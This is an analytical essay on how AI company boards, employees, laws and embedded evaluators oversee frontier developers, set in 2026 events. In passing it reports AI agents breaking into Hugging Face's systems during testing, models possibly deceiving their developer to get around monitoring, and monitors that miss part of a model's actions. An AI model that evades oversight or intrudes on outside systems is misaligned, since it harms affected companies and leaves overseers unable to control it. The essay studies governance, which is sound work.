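Hirschman worried that the people who care most about an organisation's quality, and who would do the most to raise problems, tend to leave first. Suppose three employees know about a serious flaw in a safety report, and the chances that they would raise it are 80%, 30% and 20%. If they decide independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them speaks up. That chance falls to 44% if the most outspoken employee leaves, but only to 86% if the quietest leaves instead.

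Anthropic's oversight probably lost little when Coxon left, because he had been there only a few months and did not test models for danger. OpenAI's probably lost more when Robinson left, because the people who write safety reports have a lot of influence over what outsiders learn. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding of Anthropic's own reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The same is presumably true at OpenAI. If Robinson's successor is less willing to include bad news, readers may not be able to tell.

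Matias (2026) called Robinson one of the most principled and pragmatic people he knew, and thought others should take notice when such a person gives up on solving a problem from the inside. Outsiders learned from his resignation that the person who oversaw 12 safety reports thinks the company rushes its launches. That is a reason to read the company's safety reports more sceptically, including the ones he worked on.

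Coxon's posts mainly drew attention. They reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). paddo counted 169 million views by 13 September, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, and credited the replies from serving staff for the difference. The Wall Street Journal's interview with Coxon, published 18 minutes before he posted, may also have helped, as may the recent Hugging Face attack. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people had been giving similar warnings for years.

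His posts contained no test result or undisclosed incident, so they gave a board nothing specific to investigate. They may have mattered more to his colleagues. According to The Bhutanese, he discussed his decision with many of them before leaving and found broad agreement that the industry's course was risky. He thought they stayed because of a kind of fatalism. Such private agreement seldom reaches anyone who can act on it, and each person may think that few others share their doubts, as Westphal and Bednar found among directors. After Hubinger and Marks replied in public, it was harder for people at Anthropic to believe that few others shared their doubts.

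### The July letter

Many employees had already expressed concern without resigning. In the July 2026 letter on pacing, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 signatories from OpenAI.

A company can dismiss or ignore one critic far more easily than 394, and people who sign a letter keep their jobs and their access to information. But a letter with many signatories is also vaguer, because more than a thousand people can agree that companies need a way to slow down, while few of them will know whether a particular model's monitoring works. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives before the Hugging Face breach raised a more specific concern, and the executives overruled them.

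The letter's effect is unclear. Nolan suggests that growing concern was part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer, but both companies were also investigating models that had broken into real systems. On 28 August, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

Hirschman argued that people's objections carry more weight when they can credibly leave. At OpenAI in November 2023, the prospect that staff would follow Altman to Microsoft helped force the board to take him back. The signatories of the July letter don't seem to have threatened to leave, so executives could agree with them and carry on much as before.

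### Bengio's call to leave, and the case for staying

In an open letter on 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to quit the frontier companies altogether. In Bengio (2026), he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warned against motivated reasoning, and admitted that for years he had played down the risks so that he could keep doing work he loved.

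Bengio has an interest in the answer because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI, and he told readers that it needed "people like you". He also acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has.

Whether a safety researcher should leave depends largely on what the company would do without them. If it would release the same models anyway, they can do some good by staying and finding problems first. But they may do more good by leaving if their work mainly reassures customers and regulators about models that are still dangerous. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra supports staying, since it came after the model did badly on alignment tests, and someone had to run those tests. The emails before the Hugging Face breach support leaving, because the employees who sent them had access to top executives and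 still changed nothing.

Many of those who stay worry about who would replace them. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who feel trapped because less conscientious people would take over if they stopped. The fear is reasonable, particularly if everyone who answered Bengio's call came from the most worried part of the staff. But people can use it to justify staying in almost any circumstances. Hirschman noticed that the longer people stay in a harmful organisation, the more convinced they can become that they have to stay to prevent something worse. As a safeguard, researchers could write down in advance what would make them resign, such as a launch that went ahead despite a failed test, and show the list to someone outside the company.

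Benton left Anthropic in late August to join METR. He doubts that the public will support slowing AI down while it can't see what the companies are doing, and he hopes to make independent checks work. Leaving was a way for him to keep overseeing the companies without depending on one for his job. He will still need some of his former colleagues to stay at Anthropic and talk to him.

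## Reporting laws and outside evaluators placed inside companies

In the cases described so far, overseers usually learned of a problem because an executive chose to tell them or an employee took a risk. Since January 2026, a California law has required large AI developers to pass some employees' warnings on to their directors. Delaware's courts expect directors to set up their own ways of learning about problems. Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices.

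### Who SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The ban on retaliation applies to all frontier developers, but only the large ones have to run an anonymous reporting channel.

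The law's whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", meaning those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak, Balesni and Wang would probably have qualified at OpenAI. Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might not have. California's general whistleblower law protects other staff, but mainly when they report something illegal.

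A covered employee can also report a danger that breaks no law, which is what the Right to Warn signatories wanted. The danger must be specific and substantial, and it must come from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Employees can also report violations of the law's transparency rules, such as a developer failing to follow its own published safety framework.

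### The channel, the updates and the ban on retaliation

A large developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report such concerns anonymously inside the company. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If the employee has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share the report with that person, though the law doesn't explicitly forbid it from doing so.

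These rules would have helped with some of the failures at OpenAI. The two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring could have used the reporting channel, and the directors would have received their warning within about three months if it met the law's threshold.

The reports might still not reach the people best placed to use them. If OpenAI Group PBC is legally the developer, OpenAI has to share them with that corporation's directors. Kolter and Christiano sit on the committee that can halt a launch, but they are observers on the corporation's board rather than directors, so the law would not entitle them to the reports. Anthropic's trustees are not officers or directors either.

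SB 53 bans retaliation against covered employees who, with reasonable cause, report a problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix it. The law doesn't list outside evaluators, so it would not by itself protect the kind of contact with METR that Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him for.

An employee who sues has to show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This standard is demanding, so vague reasons for a dismissal would hurt the company in court.

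The law's financial penalties are much weaker. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if, for example, a large developer fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. These penalties do not cover a badly run internal reporting channel, which employees would have to challenge under employment law. If a violation has a 50% chance of being discovered, the maximum expected penalty is $500,000, far less than a delayed launch could cost.

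Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Hugging Face breach might not have met the narrow definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was presumably well below $1 billion. It might have qualified if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk, and if this had happened outside any test designed to provoke the deception.

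### What Delaware expects of directors

Delaware's courts have held since the *Caremark* case in 1996 that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them important information about whether their company obeys the law. The two best-known cases applying this duty involved an ice cream maker and an aircraft manufacturer.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. According to the shareholder who sued, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received several warnings about contamination, but the board's minutes recorded only good news. Blue Bell answered that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the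 case proceed because managers' compliance with rules does not replace a board's own effort to monitor a risk so central to the business.

In 2021, Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim to proceed against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that managers reported on it only when they chose to, and that employees' safety complaints had no way of reaching the board. It also alleged that the directors treated the first crash largely as a publicity problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to appoint an ombudsperson for employees' concerns.

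Both courts were deciding only whether the claims could proceed, so they assumed the allegations were true. To win at trial, shareholders would have had to show that directors acted in bad faith, such as by making no real attempt to build a reporting system or by knowingly ignoring its warnings. Directors who try but do badly are usually not liable. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would probably satisfy the courts by meeting and asking questions, even if executives did not tell it something important.

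Delaware judges have also been reluctant to hold directors liable for overlooking business risks, as opposed to breaches of law. SB 53 may matter because it makes a developer's published safety framework legally binding, so a director who never asks whether the company is following it is now neglecting a legal obligation as well as a danger.

### Companies of other legal forms

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose, but Delaware's ordinary corporate law otherwise applies, including the duty to maintain a reporting system. In practice, shareholders enforce this duty by suing on the company's behalf, which investors who profit from fast launches may not want to do.

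The duty is harder to enforce at the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit corporation without shareholders. Its directors also have to act in good faith, but a lawsuit would most likely have to come from a state attorney general, and courts have rarely applied *Caremark* to charities. Anthropic's trustees elect directors but are not directors themselves, so the duty falls on the people they elect.

A Delaware limited liability company can go further and remove its managers' fiduciary duties by contract. Delaware court rulings also don't bind courts elsewhere, and SpaceX, which develops AI models as well as rockets, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. An AI developer could therefore have a weaker duty of this kind, or none, because of a choice its founders or shareholders made for unrelated reasons.

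### METR's team at Anthropic

Neither SB 53 nor the Delaware decisions give anyone independent a way to check what executives tell a board. Evaluators embedded in a company can do some of this checking. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of them ongoing access, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's staff had started work. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let outsiders examine the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal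 tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

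These terms clearly improve on earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked that review, though it made no redactions. METR had wider access for its next review, but Anthropic could still redact any non-public information, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That is much broader than the redaction categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. The difference may be because METR started its investigation in August, before the announcement.

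METR's investigation of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models shows what evaluators can find with good access. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27 weeks of one person's work, compared with less than four for the outsiders' visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach.

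METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic had said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure and conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

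Anthropic's public statement left out a doubt that readers needed to know about, so it wasn't candid enough, though it wasn't false. Anthropic's best estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. The number mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed that threshold. Readers cannot check this judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

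### OpenAI's four agreements

The agreements OpenAI signed in November give its four assessors considerably less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Safety researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised.

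Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is spending six weeks from early December checking whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team is examining whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them, including during training and internal use. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings.

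| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and records, depending on the assessment |
| Redaction | Categories set in advance | Confidential or non-public information, but not findings OpenAI merely dislikes, under Apollo's terms |
| Delay | None in the terms Сизов reports | OpenAI sees reports first and gets time to fix problems |
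| Publication | No veto, and METR can criticise redactions | Assessors write their own reports, with limits on some subjects |
| Ending | Ongoing, but by Anthropic's choice | Fixed periods for Transluce and Apollo; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |

Before the agreements, OpenAI had insisted on time to make repairs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that this was one of seven principles for outside assessors. A delay in publishing is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. It is harder to justify when the finding is that managers ignored a warning, because publishing that would not help attackers.

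Two of the limits on publication matter more. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and one of these was among the models that attacked Hugging Face. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But if only one researcher knows something, Apollo's request for confirmation could reveal who talked. Apollo may at least say when OpenAI has refused.

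In one respect, OpenAI's terms may serve oversight better than any public report could. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so the committee will see an account of OpenAI's alignment tests that no executive has edited. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. The programme could still be a step towards meeting it, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange broader access in early 2027. The 2023 computing pledge gives OpenAI's researchers reason to wait for signed terms before counting on that access.

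### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

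The auditors will therefore start before anyone has settled what they are supposed to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had raised a deeper version of this problem in September. An auditor needs a clear claim to verify, but companies don't yet make standardised claims about whether their models might escape control, and there is no agreed way to measure that. An auditor could still confirm narrower facts that would have been well worth knowing at OpenAI in 2023 and 2026, such as whether monitors were running during a test or whether a required review took place before a launch.

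OpenAI describes its November agreements as part of how it is meeting the Accord, so the deadline may change little at companies that already have evaluators. It could lead other companies to bring in outsiders for the first time. The effect will depend on whether the auditors report to executives or directors, and on what they are allowed to publish.

An internal safety team is a weaker safeguard than an outside auditor because its members work for the executives. OpenAI's own staff warned about monitoring before the breach. A team helps more if executives can't dissolve it or replace its head without the board's consent.

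### One concern, followed through each channel

Suppose a safety researcher finds that automated monitors skip about a third of what an unreleased model does during long tasks. She fears that the model could attack other companies without anyone noticing. Her manager agrees the gap exists but wants to fix it after the launch, which is 30 days away.

| Channel | Who hears of it | Where it could stop |
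| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53's anonymous channel | The staff who run it, then officers and directors | She doubts that it counts as catastrophic, or the directors' report comes after the launch |
| California's attorney general | State lawyers | They lack the expertise to judge it in time |
| The board's own reporting system | Directors responsible for safety | Executives decide it is too minor to pass on |
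| METR at Anthropic | METR's team, then the public | The team has other priorities, or Anthropic launches anyway |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, then the safety committee | It lies outside the agreed scope, and OpenAI refuses more access |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo, then the public | OpenAI won't confirm it and Apollo can't find it in the records |
| An auditor under the Accord | Whoever the contract names | The auditor checks only that monitors exist |

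The anonymous channel is the only one of these that the law requires her company to run for her, but it is slow. If the company reports to directors on a fixed date every 91 days, there is about a one in three chance that the next report falls within 30 days. Her first monthly update might arrive on the day of the launch. The law sets only a minimum, so a company could send directors any concern about an upcoming launch within a few days.

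Anonymity may not help her much either. If she has already raised the gap with her manager and only three people know about it, he can probably guess who reported it. The law would then protect her only against retaliation she could prove, and it would be hard to prove that a colleague's coolness or a dull assignment was retaliation.

An embedded evaluator could act sooner by asking for the monitoring records and measuring the gap. The evaluator's report would then rest on the records, so it might not have to mention her. She would still have to know that she was allowed to tell the evaluator about the records. At OpenAI, a finding from Transluce would reach a committee that can halt the release, though the agreement doesn't promise this would happen within 30 days. If the model was still unreleased when Transluce published, the public would not hear about the finding.

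A short written rule could remove several of these stopping points. It could allow staff to show evaluators any monitoring record, and require evaluators to send urgent findings to the board's safety committee and management at the same time.

### Whether checks lead people to hide more

Evaluators working inside a company could make its staff less candid, as close monitoring and strict boards can. Researchers might stop writing down their doubts, or discuss awkward subjects only where there is no record. The Delaware decisions might encourage a board to work more on improving its minutes than on asking better questions, because the judges relied heavily on what the minutes left out.

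This objection is strongest against checks that depend on what people volunteer. A model's transcripts and training records exist whether or not anyone wants to share them, and METR can sample both at OpenAI. Access to drafts also reveals some concealment. For example, METR could compare Anthropic's private estimate with its public one because it had read both.

Checks can also slow the growth of trust, as binding contracts did in the trust game, but a board should usually accept this when the danger is severe. It should be more careful about imposing checks on ordinary staff, because the doubts they raise on their own are more useful than anything a rule could force them to report. Evaluators could help by agreeing not to name the people they talk to.

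### Evaluators who need an invitation

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and notes that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison with bank examiners is weak because a bank can't revoke its examiners' authority.

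METR is funded by donations, which protects it from financial dependence on the companies it assesses. But it still needs those companies to invite it back, as it acknowledged after the Hugging Face investigation. The same concern shaped METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI through a process that included an option to leave silently. Goodfire could be tempted by the prospect of being bought by a company it works with. According to a report that Mowshowitz relays, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. OpenAI has to approve the Transluce staff who assess it.

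METR's recent work counts somewhat against this objection. METR suggested that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold the company thought it hadn't, and disclosed how much evidence Anthropic had removed. A captive evaluator would have been unlikely to do either. But one mildly unwelcome report is limited evidence, and outsiders can't tell how many criticisms an evaluator softened or how many evaluators a company never invited.

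Since 2002, American law has required the audit committee of a public company's board, not its management, to appoint, pay and oversee the auditors of its accounts. AI companies could similarly let a board safety committee choose outside evaluators and require its consent before anyone ended their access early. Evaluators would then depend more on the directors, who need their findings, than on the executives, whom those findings might embarrass. Gyges' objection would still partly hold, because only a government could make the access impossible to revoke.

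### What companies may reasonably keep secret

Evaluators who hold a company's secrets become targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying and failing to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, and its staff refer to unreleased models only by codename, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it, which is a good reason for OpenAI to make assessors work on its premises and devices.

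Keeping evaluators away from unreleased models would be a poor response to that danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in selling this kind of work, but the timing supports its argument, because the agents broke in during a test of models that OpenAI had not released.

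Cotra wants evidence about risk to be public because people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements they can't examine. Anthropic's redactions, for example, prevent other researchers from testing METR's reasoning or learning from its methods. But a full account of how a company trains its models could speed up less careful competitors.

Directors don't pose that problem, because they already have a duty to keep the company's secrets. They should get evaluators' reports without redactions, as OpenAI's committee will from Transluce. In the public version, the company could set an expiry date for each redaction. Details of a weakness would stay secret until the company had fixed it, and figures on computing power would stay secret until they were too old to help a rival. The evaluator could then publish the removed text, and readers could see whether the company had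 been protecting a trade secret or hiding something embarrassing.
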